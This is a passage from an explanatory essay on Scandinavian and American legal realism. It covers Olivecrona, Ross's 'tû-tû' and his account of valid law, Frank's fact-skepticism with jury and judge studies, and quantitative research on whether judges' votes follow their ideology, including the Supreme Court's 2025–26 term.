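Olivecrona left the workings of the mind to psychologists and offered little evidence that reverence for the constitution is as widespread as he supposed. Some people probably obey because it is convenient. But his account explains why old laws often survive a revolution, which the will theory cannot. He thought people build their interests around a law once it is in place and keep respecting it after they overthrow the constitution that produced it.

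Golding (2005) reports in *Rights, Performatives, and Promises in Karl Olivecrona's Legal Theory* that Olivecrona also had two complaints about the American prediction theory. First, a forecast about a lawsuit depends on too many conditions, such as whether anyone sues, whether the witnesses tell the truth and whether the court believes them. Second, replacing "right" with a forecast does not explain what people use the word for. Olivecrona thought "right" was a "hollow word" that works like "pound". Nobody can point to a pound apart from the notes that represent it, but people count pounds according to shared rules. In the same way, "right of property" connects the rules about acquiring things to the rules about theft and damages.

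Olivecrona compared such words to traffic lights, which he thought make drivers stop without expressing any idea. Golding objects that he knows what a red light means even when he is not driving. His objection seems right and suggests that a word can have meaning without naming an object.

### Removing the word "ownership"

Alf Ross, who taught law at Copenhagen, gave the clearest version of the junction idea in his essay *Tû-tû*, published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957. He invented a Pacific tribe, the Noît-cif, whose name is "fiction" spelled backwards. They believe that anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Nobody can say what tû-tû is. But the rules still imply that a man who has eaten the chief's food must undergo the ceremony, and that conclusion does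 not mention tû-tû.

Ross argued that "ownership" works in the same way. Take three facts and two consequences:

- F1: she bought the boat.
- F2: she inherited the boat.
- F3: she has openly held the boat for as long as the law requires.
- C1: she can recover the boat from anyone who takes it.
- C2: she can claim damages from anyone who harms it.

Using O for "she owns the boat", we need five rules: F1 → O, F2 → O, F3 → O, O → C1 and O → C2. Suppose she inherited the boat and a neighbour has taken it. F2 is true, so O is true, so C1 follows. Without O, we need six rules, one from each fact to each consequence. One of them, F2 → C1, gives the same answer directly. The other five also give the same results as going through O, so O never changes a result.

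The word does save space. With *m* facts and *n* consequences, lawyers need *m* + *n* rules if they use it and *m* × *n* without it. For ten facts and twenty consequences, that is 30 rules instead of 200. Removing the word is also harder than the example suggests, because buying a boat normally makes someone its owner only if the seller owned it. To avoid the word altogether, a lawyer would have to trace the boat back through every earlier sale.

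Ross concluded that "ownership" refers to nothing. His argument supports a weaker conclusion, that owning something is not a fact beyond the facts and consequences that the rules connect. The word can still mean that one of those facts is true and that all the consequences therefore follow.

Even the weaker conclusion is useful. Suppose a buyer has paid for a machine that the seller has not yet delivered. Lawyers may argue about who really owns it, when they could ask separately who bears the loss if it burns and whose creditors can seize it. The scheme also shows where the circularity that Cohen found in the trade-name cases arises. Courts treated a name's value as the fact that leads to O, although that value came from the protection that O was supposed to justify.

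Removing O leaves some of what troubled Hägerström, because the remaining rules are still written in terms of what she "can claim" and what others must pay. Ross therefore also had to explain, without appealing to invisible powers, what it means for such a rule to be the law of a country.

### Valid law as rules that judges feel bound by

Ross (1959), in *On Law and Justice*, began with an observer who doesn't know the rules of chess and watches people play it. She sees that they always move bishops diagonally and nearly always avoid certain openings. She cannot tell from behaviour alone which regularity is a rule and which is only a habit. To find out, she has to learn which moves the players feel bound to make or avoid.

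Ross treated law in the same way. In his view, a rule is valid law in a country if one can expect judges to use it in their reasoning because they feel bound by it as a rule of their society. To say that a section of a statute is valid Danish law is to predict that if someone brings a case in which the court finds the facts the section describes, and the law has not changed in the meantime, the section will form part of the court's reasoning. A new statute can therefore be valid law before any court has applied it. Validity is also a matter of degree, since one can be more or less confident that judges will use a rule.

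This prediction is about judges' reasoning and does not depend on whether anyone sues. The supplier who will probably never have to pay his buyer still has a legal duty in Ross's sense, because judges would rely on the rule about damages if the buyer sued and proved the breach. One bribed judge does not make the rule invalid, as long as judges in general still feel bound by it.

Hart reviewed the book in 1959 and raised much the same objection he later made to Holmes. A scholar who calls a rule valid may be predicting what judges will do and feel, but a judge who says the same thing is recognising that the rule meets the tests her legal system accepts.

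Ross replied that he had been analysing scholars' statements about a country's law, and he agreed that a judge who applies a rule is not predicting anything. He blamed the translation for part of the misunderstanding. Danish has one word, *gældende*, for law that is in force, and another, *gyldig*, for something like a valid will, but his translator had used "valid" for both. The legal theorist Millard explains that Ross separated the claim that a rule exists as a social fact from the claim that people have a moral obligation to obey it, and recommended using only the factual sense to describe law. The catalogue entry for a new Oxford translation (2019) calls the first translation poor and abridged, and says it misrepresented his views. In *A Straw Man Revisited*, Holtermann (2016) argues that Hart's criticism was fundamentally mistaken.

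The reply answers Hart's charge that Ross treated judges as predicting decisions, but it does not fully explain what judges are doing when they disagree. For Ross, a judge who applies a rule is using directive language, which is neither true nor false. But in *Fischer*, Roberts and Barrett each gave reasons why the other had misread the statute, and Hart's account explains that better. Ross's appeal to feelings is also doubtful if he meant it literally, because a judge can apply a tax statute correctly without feeling anything in particular. His theory is more plausible if feeling bound means being disposed to use the rule and to regard departures from it as wrong, but this reading brings him close to Hart.

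### From judges' minds to an officeholder's wishes

Oliphant and Llewellyn also thought judges decide alike, but they attributed this to a shared response to the facts. Ross expected judges to share a more specifically legal outlook about which sources they must use and how. The sources he discussed were legislation, precedent, custom and a broader cultural tradition he called "reason". He knew judges also have personal attitudes, but he thought scholars could describe a country's law only because judges share this outlook. Hutcheson's hunch, by contrast, was his own, so anyone who wanted to predict it would have needed to know him.

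The Scandinavians largely accepted that law exists only in officials' minds, an idea that partly underlies the worry that a law-following AI would serve whoever holds office. But the idea does not imply that law is whatever the current officeholder wants. If a country's hundred judges all feel bound by a statute that caps rents, neither a minister nor any single judge can change the law just by wanting to. Suppose a minister who dislikes the cap writes to tell the judges to ignore it. If they feel bound by statutes and not by ministers' letters, the cap is still valid law in Ross's sense. Olivecrona would add that the minister owes her own power to the same attitudes, so she has to get a repeal through parliament to change the rule. If one judge follows her letter anyway, lawyers can expect an appeal court to reverse him.

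This protection is weaker where the shared outlook does not settle a question. All nine justices in *Fischer* accepted the statute as binding and knew the same canons but still disagreed, so a forecaster would have needed to know something about each of them. No higher court could correct them either.

The outlook itself can also change. Olivecrona thought revolutionaries succeed by using force and propaganda to redirect people's loyalty, and he saw no sharp line between their lawmaking and ordinary lawmaking. If the minister gradually replaced the hundred judges with people who felt bound by her letters, the letters would become valid law on Ross's account, which would give no ground for calling the new judges mistaken. The law's independence from the people in office therefore depends on how many judges share the outlook and how long it survives new appointments, neither of which the Scandinavians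 measured.

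## How uncertain is the finding of facts at trial?

Ross's theory predicts which rules judges will use, but not what facts they will find. Anyone about to sue needs to know both. Jerome Frank, an American lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, believed that the main uncertainty in law is what facts trial courts will find, a view called fact-skepticism. He thought legal writers had concentrated on the rules and neglected this problem.

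### Rule-skeptics and fact-skeptics

Frank (1949) divided the realists into two groups in a preface to a later printing of *Law and the Modern Mind* (first published in 1930). He added the division because critics had assumed he was complaining about uncertain rules.

Rule-skeptics, of whom Llewellyn is the leading example, distrust the "paper rules" in judicial opinions. They look for "real rules" that describe what courts actually do, and hope lawyers can use them to predict decisions. Frank objected that they studied appellate opinions almost exclusively, and by that stage the facts are usually settled. Fact-skeptics, among whom he counted himself and the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, also distrust paper rules, but they think even perfect rules would leave most lawsuits unpredictable, because nobody can foresee which witnesses a judge or jury will believe.

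Witnesses may misperceive an event, misremember it or lie about it. The judge or jurors then react to the witnesses, and Frank thought those reactions depend partly on prejudice. Outsiders can sometimes guess at racial, political or economic prejudices, but a juror may also distrust women with red hair or men with high voices without knowing it. An appeal court can seldom correct the resulting mistakes, because it has only a printed record of the testimony. Frank used the term "Upper-Court Myth" for the belief that clear rules and appeals remove most of the uncertainty.

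Roscoe Pound, the long-time dean of Harvard Law School, had argued that courts apply fixed rules almost mechanically in property and commercial cases. Frank replied with the example of a promissory note, which is a written promise to pay money. One side can nearly always allege fraud, mistake or an alteration to the note. Two judges trying the same case could then state the same rules in their opinions and still reach different results, because Judge Alpha might believe the person claiming the money while Judge Beta believes the person who signed the note.

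### Rule times facts

In *Say It with Music* (1948), Frank summarised the conventional theory of judging as R × F = D, where R is the legal rule, F the facts and D the decision. He replaced F with SF, for subjective facts, because a court can apply a rule only to what it believes happened.

Suppose Mr. Angry sues Mr. Brash for hitting him in the eye on a certain Thursday. One witness swears that he saw the blow, and two others swear that they were with Brash all day and saw no such thing. If the judge believes the first witness and applies the right rule, the decision is legally sound and no appeal court can say that he made a mistake, even if Brash never touched Angry.

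A lawyer can put probabilities into the formula, though it is not meant as arithmetic. Suppose she is 95% sure that a court will accept her reading of the rule. She also has to prove that a seller promised a machine would run at a certain speed, and that the machine did not. She puts the chances that the court will accept these facts at 0.8 and 0.7, and treats them as independent. Her chance of winning is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. If legal research made her certain of the rule, her chance would rise only to 56%. If the seller instead admitted both facts, it would rise to 95%.

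The assumption of independence matters because, if both facts rest on the same witness, a court that believes him about one will probably believe him about the other. In the extreme case, where any court that accepts the less likely fact also accepts the other, her chance is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%.

Frank also doubted that judges keep R and F apart. As a young lawyer he took part in a week-long trial in which the judge ruled against his side on every doubtful question of evidence, then decided the case in his client's favour. A year later the judge explained that he had made up his mind on the first day that Frank's client, a hard-working woman, should not lose her property to a rich plaintiff. He thought the legal rule favoured the plaintiff but was unjust, so he "decided to lick him on the facts". The plaintiff had nothing to appeal because the judge had ruled for him on every point of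 law during the trial.

This judge started with the decision (D) and worked back to the facts (F). Frank suspected that judges seldom do this deliberately and more often do it without noticing. His story can't show how common the practice is, but experimenters have since tested judges on cases with more and less sympathetic defendants.

### Judges and juries at the same trial

In the best-known study, *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges in 8,000 civil and criminal jury trials how they would have decided without a jury. The judges agreed with the jury in 79% of personal injury cases, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, and in 75% of criminal cases, according to *Jury Research in America*. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) found essentially the same rate in criminal trials held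 almost fifty years after those Kalven and Zeisel studied.

These figures put a lower limit on error. If every defendant had one correct verdict, either the judge or the jury was wrong in each of the 25% of criminal cases where they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 12.5%. It could be much higher, because a judge and jury who believe the same lying witness will agree on the wrong verdict.

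But some of the disagreement is probably not about the facts. Farrell and Givelber (2010) note in *Liberation Reconsidered* that when judges and juries disagree in criminal cases, the jury is nearly always more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel suggested that close evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law. Eisenberg and colleagues also found that judges convict more often than juries when the evidence is of middling strength. A juror and a judge may agree that the defendant probably did it and still differ over how sure they need to be to convict. Leniency explains the disagreement in personal injury cases less easily, because juries in those cases were no more inclined than judges to favour plaintiffs.

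Exonerations are more direct evidence of error, but only of wrongful convictions. The National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,000 people convicted in the United States and cleared since 1989. Some had pleaded guilty, so no trial court had weighed the evidence. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Lawyers re-examine death sentences far more closely than other convictions, so the rate for ordinary crimes is unknown.

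### The *Scott v. Harris* video

Judges can disagree about the facts even when they have video and don't have to rely on witnesses' memories, which were much of what worried Frank. In 2001, Victor Harris fled when police in Georgia tried to stop him for driving at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. After about six minutes and nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down. Harris sued, arguing that Scott had used unreasonable force. Juries normally decide disputed facts in such cases, but in *Scott v. Harris* (2007) the U.S. Supreme Court held, eight to one, that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's account after watching the police video. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, thought the same video supported Harris.

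Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans and asked them to judge it as jurors would. About three-quarters agreed that the danger Harris posed justified the ramming. Those who disagreed were disproportionately Black, liberal or egalitarian. The researchers then used a statistical model of the answers to simulate viewers such as "Ron", a rich, conservative white man from Arizona who respects hierarchy, and "Linda", a Black liberal from Pennsylvania with a modest salary and egalitarian values. The table gives the estimated share of people like each of them who would agree with each statement.

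| Statement | Ron | Average American | Linda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's driving put the public in deadly danger | 93% | 88% | 67% |
| The danger justified ramming his car | 87% | 78% | 36% |
| Harris was more at fault than the police | 94% | 79% | 29% |

People like Ron and people like Linda are 26 points apart on the danger, 51 on the ramming and 65 on fault. Most people like Linda agreed with the Court that the driver was dangerous, but they blamed the police at least as much as the driver. The results therefore support Frank most strongly on questions that mix fact with judgment, such as whether someone acted reasonably. American courts often leave those questions to juries.

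The study also counts against part of Frank's theory. He thought hidden biases were too personal to form patterns, but the viewers' reactions partly followed their politics, race and values. Even so, their recorded characteristics accounted for only about 4% to 14% of the variation in their answers, depending on the question, so a lawyer who knew all of this about a juror would be largely guessing. Kahan and colleagues did not claim to predict verdicts, since their viewers heard no witnesses or lawyers and did not deliberate.

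### Information a judge must ignore

Courts exclude some relevant evidence for policy reasons. For example, they keep settlement offers out of the trial so that people can negotiate freely. When a judge sits without a jury, she may have to rule on such evidence and then disregard it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can do this. They gave short written cases to 265 American judges and added inadmissible information to some copies.

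In one test, judges set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Those who read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks awarded $2.21 million on average, while those who saw no figure awarded $808,000. In a parallel test with a demand of $175,000, judges who saw the demand awarded $612,000 on average, and those who did not awarded $1.4 million. The materials reminded the judges that settlement talks are inadmissible.

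In another case, judges had to decide whether a film studio had promised a consultant a producer credit. Of those who saw only the admissible evidence, 56% found for the consultant. The others also read part of a taped conversation in which he told his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of those who ruled that the conversation was privileged, and therefore unusable, 29% found for him. In a sexual assault case, 49% of judges who knew nothing of the complainant's sexual history convicted, compared with 20% of those who read about it and ruled it inadmissible.

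Judges who exclude evidence may already differ from those who admit it. But the pattern is much the same among all the judges who saw the material, with 28% finding for the consultant and 17% convicting in the assault case. The judges were better at ignoring some other kinds of information. They ignored a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer, and they ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it.

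These were brief cases on paper, and judges may try harder when real people are affected. The results also don't show that the judges got the facts wrong. The consultant's admission was the best evidence in his case, so the judges it influenced probably came closer to the truth by breaking the rule. But a lawyer who predicted their decisions from the admissible evidence alone would have done badly.

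### How far the argument reaches

Most disputes settle before trial. Frank conceded that when nobody disputes the facts, able lawyers can usually guess the result. He also wrote, from experience and without a count, that testimony conflicts in most lawsuits. Trials, like appeals, draw the harder cases, so Kalven and Zeisel's 25% rate of disagreement between judge and jury does not apply to defendants who plead guilty.

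Uncertainty about the facts still matters in cases that settle, because it affects the amount they settle for. If the lawyer with a 53% chance of winning is claiming $100,000, her claim is worth about $53,000 before costs. A seller who shares her estimate will not offer the full amount, even if they are both sure of the law.

Frank's explanation of why lawyers overlook all this is much weaker than his argument about witnesses, which does not depend on it. Drawing on Freud and the child psychologist Jean Piaget, he argued that adults who long for certainty in law are partly seeking a substitute for the father they depended on as children. He called this a partial explanation and listed fourteen others, but little evidence supports it, and Llewellyn thought it was a distraction.

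Llewellyn and Pound also objected that judges' shared training and tradition make their decisions more uniform. Frank answered that training does not affect a judge's private reactions to a witness, and that jurors have no such training. The differences between judges given similar cases suggest he was at least partly right.

Better procedure can reduce some of the error. Frank wanted judges to examine their own prejudices, but Kahan and colleagues cite research showing that people detect such bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Keeping information that could bias a decision from the person who makes it is more promising. Wistrich and colleagues suggest, for example, that a judge who runs settlement talks should not preside over the trial.

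Telling jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence they have already heard does not fully work, according to *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. That would make sense if people often choose to use information they have been told to disregard, as *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Uri, 2019) argues.

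If the lawyer's client was telling the truth, and such reforms raised the chance that a court would accept each of the lawyer's two facts to 90%, her chance of winning would rise from 53% to 77%, a larger gain than any further legal research could give her.

Fact-skepticism is a much weaker objection to the idea that people can know their legal duties. Mr. Brash knows whether he hit Mr. Angry, and he can know that the law forbade it without guessing what any witness will say. His lawyer, who was not there, has to predict which witnesses a judge will believe.

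## Do judges' votes follow their ideology?

Nine justices can read the same papers and vote differently. Frank's point about unreliable witnesses can't explain this. Many American political scientists explain it by ideology, meaning a judge's general political outlook on a scale from liberal to conservative. Most of the original realists had little interest in this explanation, but researchers can test it by counting votes.

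### The attitudinal model

The attitudinal model is the theory that Supreme Court justices vote according to their ideological attitudes toward the facts of a case. The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth set it out in a 1993 book and defended it in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model Revisited* (2002). In a passage that *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts* quotes, they attributed William Rehnquist's votes to his extreme conservatism and Thurgood Marshall's to his extreme liberalism.

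The facts still matter in this model. The U.S. Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches" by the police. Cases can be placed on a line that runs from a search of a car with a warrant to a search of a bedroom without one. Each justice has a point on the line beyond which she calls a search unreasonable, and a liberal's point comes earlier than a conservative's. They vote alike on searches near either end and disagree about those that fall between their two points. According to the model, ideology decides where each justice's point lies because the word "unreasonable" doesn't specify one.

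Segal and Spaeth built the model for the Supreme Court because its justices are unusually free. They serve for life, no higher court can reverse them, and they choose nearly all their cases, so they can turn down those with an obvious legal answer. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, add that a justice cannot be promoted to a higher court and has little prospect of becoming Chief Justice. A federal trial judge also serves for life, but she has to take the cases that come to her, an appeals court can reverse her, and she may want a promotion.

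Segal and Spaeth open their second book with *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 decision that stopped Florida's recount in the presidential election. The five most conservative justices had usually resisted claims under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, but they accepted George W. Bush's. The two most liberal justices usually supported such claims but found no merit in this one. Both groups departed from their usual positions, so a justice's general view of equal protection explains these votes poorly. The other two justices fit this pattern less well, because they saw an equal protection problem but thought Florida could fix it. Segal and Spaeth warn against generalising from a single case.

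### Scores from newspaper editorials

To test the model, a researcher has to measure a justice's ideology without using her votes. If he calls her conservative because of her votes, using her conservatism to explain those votes is circular. Segal and Cover, in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (1989), avoided this by using editorials that four newspapers published between a justice's nomination and confirmation. The New York Times and the Washington Post leaned left, while the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune leaned right.

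Coders labelled each relevant paragraph liberal, moderate or conservative. The score is the number of liberal paragraphs minus the number of conservative ones, divided by the total number labelled, so it runs from −1 to 1. A nominee with 12 liberal, 4 moderate and 4 conservative paragraphs would score (12 − 4)/20, or 0.4.

Segal and Cover compared the scores of 18 justices with how often each had voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 that there is no such pattern. Segal (2017), in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This*, notes that a survey of psychological research found a typical correlation between attitudes and behaviour of only about 0.3. He also reports how the result held up as researchers added justices and years:

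| Justices | Votes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy | Civil liberties, 1953–1988 | 0.80 |
| Hugo Black to Clarence Thomas | Civil liberties, 1946–1992 | 0.69 |
| Earl Warren to Ruth Bader Ginsburg | Civil liberties, 1953–1999 | 0.76 |
| The eight justices serving just before the 2016 term | Roberts Court | 0.94 |

The second figure is lower because it includes Franklin Roosevelt's and Harry Truman's appointees, for whom Segal, Epstein and colleagues found less robust results. In *Measuring Political Preferences* (1996), Epstein and Mershon also found that the scores worked well for some periods and poorly for others, and advised scholars to think hard before using them outside civil liberties cases.

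Eight justices are too few to establish Segal's conclusion that the relationship has grown stronger. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.70 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.94 and about 0.53 to 0.92 for the original 0.80, so the two overlap.

The political scientist Howard Gillman complained in a 2003 symposium in the newsletter *Law and Courts* that Segal and Spaeth had selected the cases that best suited their model. He challenged them to use a sample of all the Court's decisions. They did so in the same issue, leaving out only boundary disputes between states, and the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757. This answers the charge that they picked convenient topics, but it doesn't address the fact that the justices themselves choose which cases to hear.

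The correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the justices' voting records are. If eight justices voted for the liberal side between 48% and 52% of the time, and their order matched the editorials' ranking, the correlation could still be 0.94. Because each justice's figure is an average over many cases, the correlation doesn't show how well ideology predicts a single vote either.

### Ideal points from votes

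An editorial score stays fixed for a justice's whole career. In 2002 the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn published a method that uses votes to estimate a new score for each justice every term. The score is an ideal point, a number that places a judge on an ideological scale. The model behind it gives the probability that a justice casts a conservative vote:

P(vote) = Φ(βθ − α)

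- θ (theta) is the justice's ideal point, and a higher number means more conservative.
- β (beta) is how sharply the case divides conservatives from liberals.
- α (alpha) is how far the case pushes every justice toward the liberal side. A negative α pushes them all toward the conservative side.
- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%.

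The formula follows from a simple model of choice. In this model, the conservative outcome of a case is at point *c* on the ideological scale and the liberal outcome is at point *l*. A justice dislikes each outcome by the square of its distance from her ideal point, θ. Her preference for the conservative outcome is then (θ − *l*)² − (θ − *c*)², which simplifies to 2(*c* − *l*)θ − (*c*² − *l*²). So β is 2(*c* − *l*) and α is *c*² − *l*². A normally distributed random term represents everything else that might sway her, and she votes conservative if the sum of her preference and this term is above zero.

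If *c* is 0.25 and *l* is −0.25, then β is 1 and α is 0. The first row of the table shows how three judges would vote in that case, and the other rows show what happens when β is close to zero.

| Case | Judge at 1.5 | Judge at 0.3 | Judge at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, α = 0 | 93% | 62% | 7% |
| β = 0.1, α = 0 | 56% | 51% | 44% |
| β = 0.1, α = −1.5 | 95% | 94% | 91% |

A small β means the two outcomes lie close together ideologically, so a judge's ideology hardly affects her vote. In the last row, nearly every judge votes for the conservative side whatever their ideology, as they might if a statute were clear.

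Real justices have been about this far apart. Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 2010* lists Martin-Quinn scores for 2010 of 1.407 for Chief Justice John Roberts, 0.587 for Anthony Kennedy and −1.431 for Elena Kagan. Clarence Thomas's score was much higher, at 3.335.

A researcher knows only the votes, so a computer has to estimate the ideal points and the values of β and α together, choosing those that best fit the votes. It uses only divided decisions, because a unanimous one gives no information about how the justices differ. Two justices can therefore have very different scores and still agree in most of their cases.

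These scores are useful for forecasting next term's votes or tracking whether a justice has moved, but they cannot independently explain the votes they are calculated from. They also do not necessarily measure politics. If nine judges disagreed only about how literally to read statutes, and did so consistently, the method would still rank them and give each one a score.

### What counts as a liberal vote?

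Anyone who compares judges' politics with their decisions has to label each decision liberal or conservative. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Michael Livermore argued in a 2009 law review article that these labels are often open to dispute. They also complained that these studies leave out the legal arguments in a case and the discussions among the judges.

Researchers usually classify votes as liberal or conservative by mechanical rules. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler 2026) uses data that count every vote for a criminal defendant as liberal. Under that rule, the five conservative justices who sided with the accused Capitol rioter in *Fischer* cast liberal votes, and the liberals Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan cast conservative ones, though few people who followed the case would have described the votes that way.

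A rule that mislabels cases at random adds noise, which makes the link between ideology and votes look weaker than it is. A coder who knew how each justice had voted and labelled the cases to match would be a more serious problem, because he would create the pattern he was looking for, but mechanical rules at least prevent this.

### Appeals courts and trial courts

The federal appeals courts offer a better test than the Supreme Court because they must decide the appeals that losing parties bring, and they assign judges to panels of three almost at random. Panels of different political make-up in the same court and year therefore get similar cases on average, so a difference in their results probably comes from the judges.

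Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler compared more than 32,000 panels from 2017 to 2025. The table gives their estimates for panels with no judges appointed by Donald Trump.

| Judges on the panel | Conservative outcomes |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 46% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 53% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 62% |
| Three Republican appointees | 68% |

Each additional Republican appointee raises the share by about seven points. If an all-Republican panel replaced an all-Democratic one in every case, at least 22 results in 100 would change. The number could be higher, because some results might change in the liberal direction and offset conservative changes in the net figure. Trump's appointees dissented more often from liberal majorities than other Republican appointees did, but they made no detectable difference to who won.

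These courts have only about seven dissents for every hundred majority opinions, so most of the gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels has to come from unanimous decisions. Judges may also go along with colleagues they disagree with. A low rate of dissent is therefore poor evidence that politics doesn't matter on an appeals court.

The study covers published opinions, but most federal appeals end in unpublished ones, which tend to involve easier questions, so the gap across all appeals is probably smaller than 22 points. The gap also varies by subject. In their 2006 book *Are Judges Political?*, Cass Sunstein and three colleagues studied areas of law they had chosen partly because they expected politics to matter. They reported that Democratic appointees on the appeals courts cast liberal votes 52% of the time and Republican appointees 40%. Even among these areas, they found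 no significant difference in criminal appeals, in disputes over federal and state power, or in claims that the government had taken private property. Recent research has concentrated on guns and religion, where the differences are large, but Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler calculate that these subjects make up less than 5% of appeals.

The gap is also fairly new. In data going back to 1925, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler find little difference between the parties' appointees until the middle of the century, and a wide divergence only from the 1970s. Judges may have become more ideological, or the appointing party may have become a better guide to an ideology that judges always had. Epstein finds in *Partisanship "All the Way Down" on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2023) that the justices' party and ideology now match more closely than ever before. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), by contrast, two of the four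 dissenters, John Paul Stevens and David Souter, were Republican appointees.

Epstein and colleagues found that ideology influences judges less in the appeals courts than in the Supreme Court, and least in the trial courts. One would expect this pattern if precedent, the risk of reversal and the larger share of easy cases all limit a judge's choices. The evidence from individual trial courts is mixed. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler cite a 2026 study that found no partisan differences among Washington trial judges in the January 6 prosecutions. They also cite a 2020 study in which Trump's trial judges had the most conservative record of any president's appointees since the 1960s, though that study did not adjust for differences between the judges' cases.

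State judges show a similar pattern. In a 1961 study of 313 judges on state and federal supreme courts, which Segal describes, Stuart Nagel found that Democrats voted significantly more liberally than Republicans in twelve of fifteen areas of law. He used only divided decisions, which makes the parties look further apart than they were across all cases.

### The Supreme Court's 2025–26 term

Republican presidents appointed six of the nine current justices: Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Democratic presidents appointed Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson. The table groups the votes in the 57 argued cases listed in Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*.

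| Vote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 25 | 44% |
| 8–1 or 7–2 | 9 | 16% |
| 6–3, Republican against Democratic appointees | 13 | 23% |
| 6–3, any other line-up | 3 | 5% |
| 5–4 | 7 | 12% |

Justice Neil Gorsuch has defended the Court by pointing to how often it is unanimous, according to KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026). His point has some force, because a shared political outlook may explain why three Republican appointees agree on an appeals panel, but it can't explain why Thomas and Jackson vote together. The 44% share of unanimous decisions is also close to the 20-year average of 45% that Fritze's *How the Supreme Court expanded Trump's power* takes from the news site SCOTUSblog.

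By contrast, the three Democratic appointees were the dissenters in 13 of the 16 decisions that split 6–3. If the dissenters had been three justices picked at random, the chance of this in any one case would have been 1 in 84. Thomas and Jackson reached the same result in 52% of the cases they both heard, but in only about one in seven of those that were not unanimous.

The Court split along party lines in many of the most important cases, including those that weakened the Voting Rights Act, removed limits on what parties can spend together with their candidates, let states keep transgender girls off girls' sports teams, and gave the president more power to fire the heads of independent agencies. But the president also lost major cases. Roberts, Barrett and Gorsuch joined the three liberals to strike down his emergency tariffs, and Roberts and Barrett joined the liberals to preserve birthright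 citizenship.

These figures vary a lot from year to year. Party-line 6–3 decisions made up nearly 14% of decisions from 2020 to 2024, according to KION, and 9% in 2024–25, according to Schramm (2026), in *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?* The share more than doubled in a year with the same nine justices on the Court. Their attitudes are unlikely to have changed that quickly, so the cases probably did. Fritze notes that many of Trump's most disputed policies reached the Court for full argument only this term. A single term's statistics therefore reflect the mix of cases as much as the justices themselves.

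The Court's choice of cases also limits what the figures can show. It accepts fewer than 1% of requests, so the 57 cases were chosen from several thousand. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* argues that cases seldom get that far unless the law is unclear, and that it is no surprise if politics then drives the votes. But ideology may matter in the refused cases too, because the lower court's decision stands and the party of the judges who made it may have affected the result.

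The table also leaves out most of the rulings the full Court made. In *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026), the law professor Steve Vladeck counts 133 rulings on emergency applications during the term. In many of these applications, someone asks the Court to suspend a lower court's order while the case continues. Vladeck reports that the justices again divided along ideological lines.

### Ideology or judicial philosophy?

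A consistent split between the two parties' appointees might reflect different theories of law. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the conservative justices read the Constitution by its original public meaning and statutes by their plain text. Most of them also believe that the Constitution gives the president control of the executive branch. On this account, they let Trump fire agency heads because those officials belong to his branch, but stopped him from imposing tariffs because only Congress could authorise them. The institute is not neutral, since it filed briefs in six of the term's cases.

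Cases where a justice's legal method and her politics lead to different results separate the two explanations. The tariff case is of limited use here because many free-market conservatives dislike tariffs. *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) is a better example. The Court held, five to four, that a jury must find any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. Antonin Scalia and Thomas, two of the most conservative justices, relied on the historical role of juries and voted for the defendant, while the liberal Stephen Breyer voted for the state. No single cutoff on a left-to-right ranking of the justices produces that split, so β in the voting formula was close to zero.

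Cases like *Apprendi* show that legal philosophy sometimes affects votes, but they don't show how often. In most politically charged cases, ideology and legal philosophy predict the same votes, partly because presidents choose nominees whose philosophy they expect to produce results they like. A justice may also have adopted a philosophy because she liked the results it produced. The newspaper scores don't separate the two explanations, because many nominees had already served as judges and the editorial writers were reacting to their legal opinions as well as their politics.

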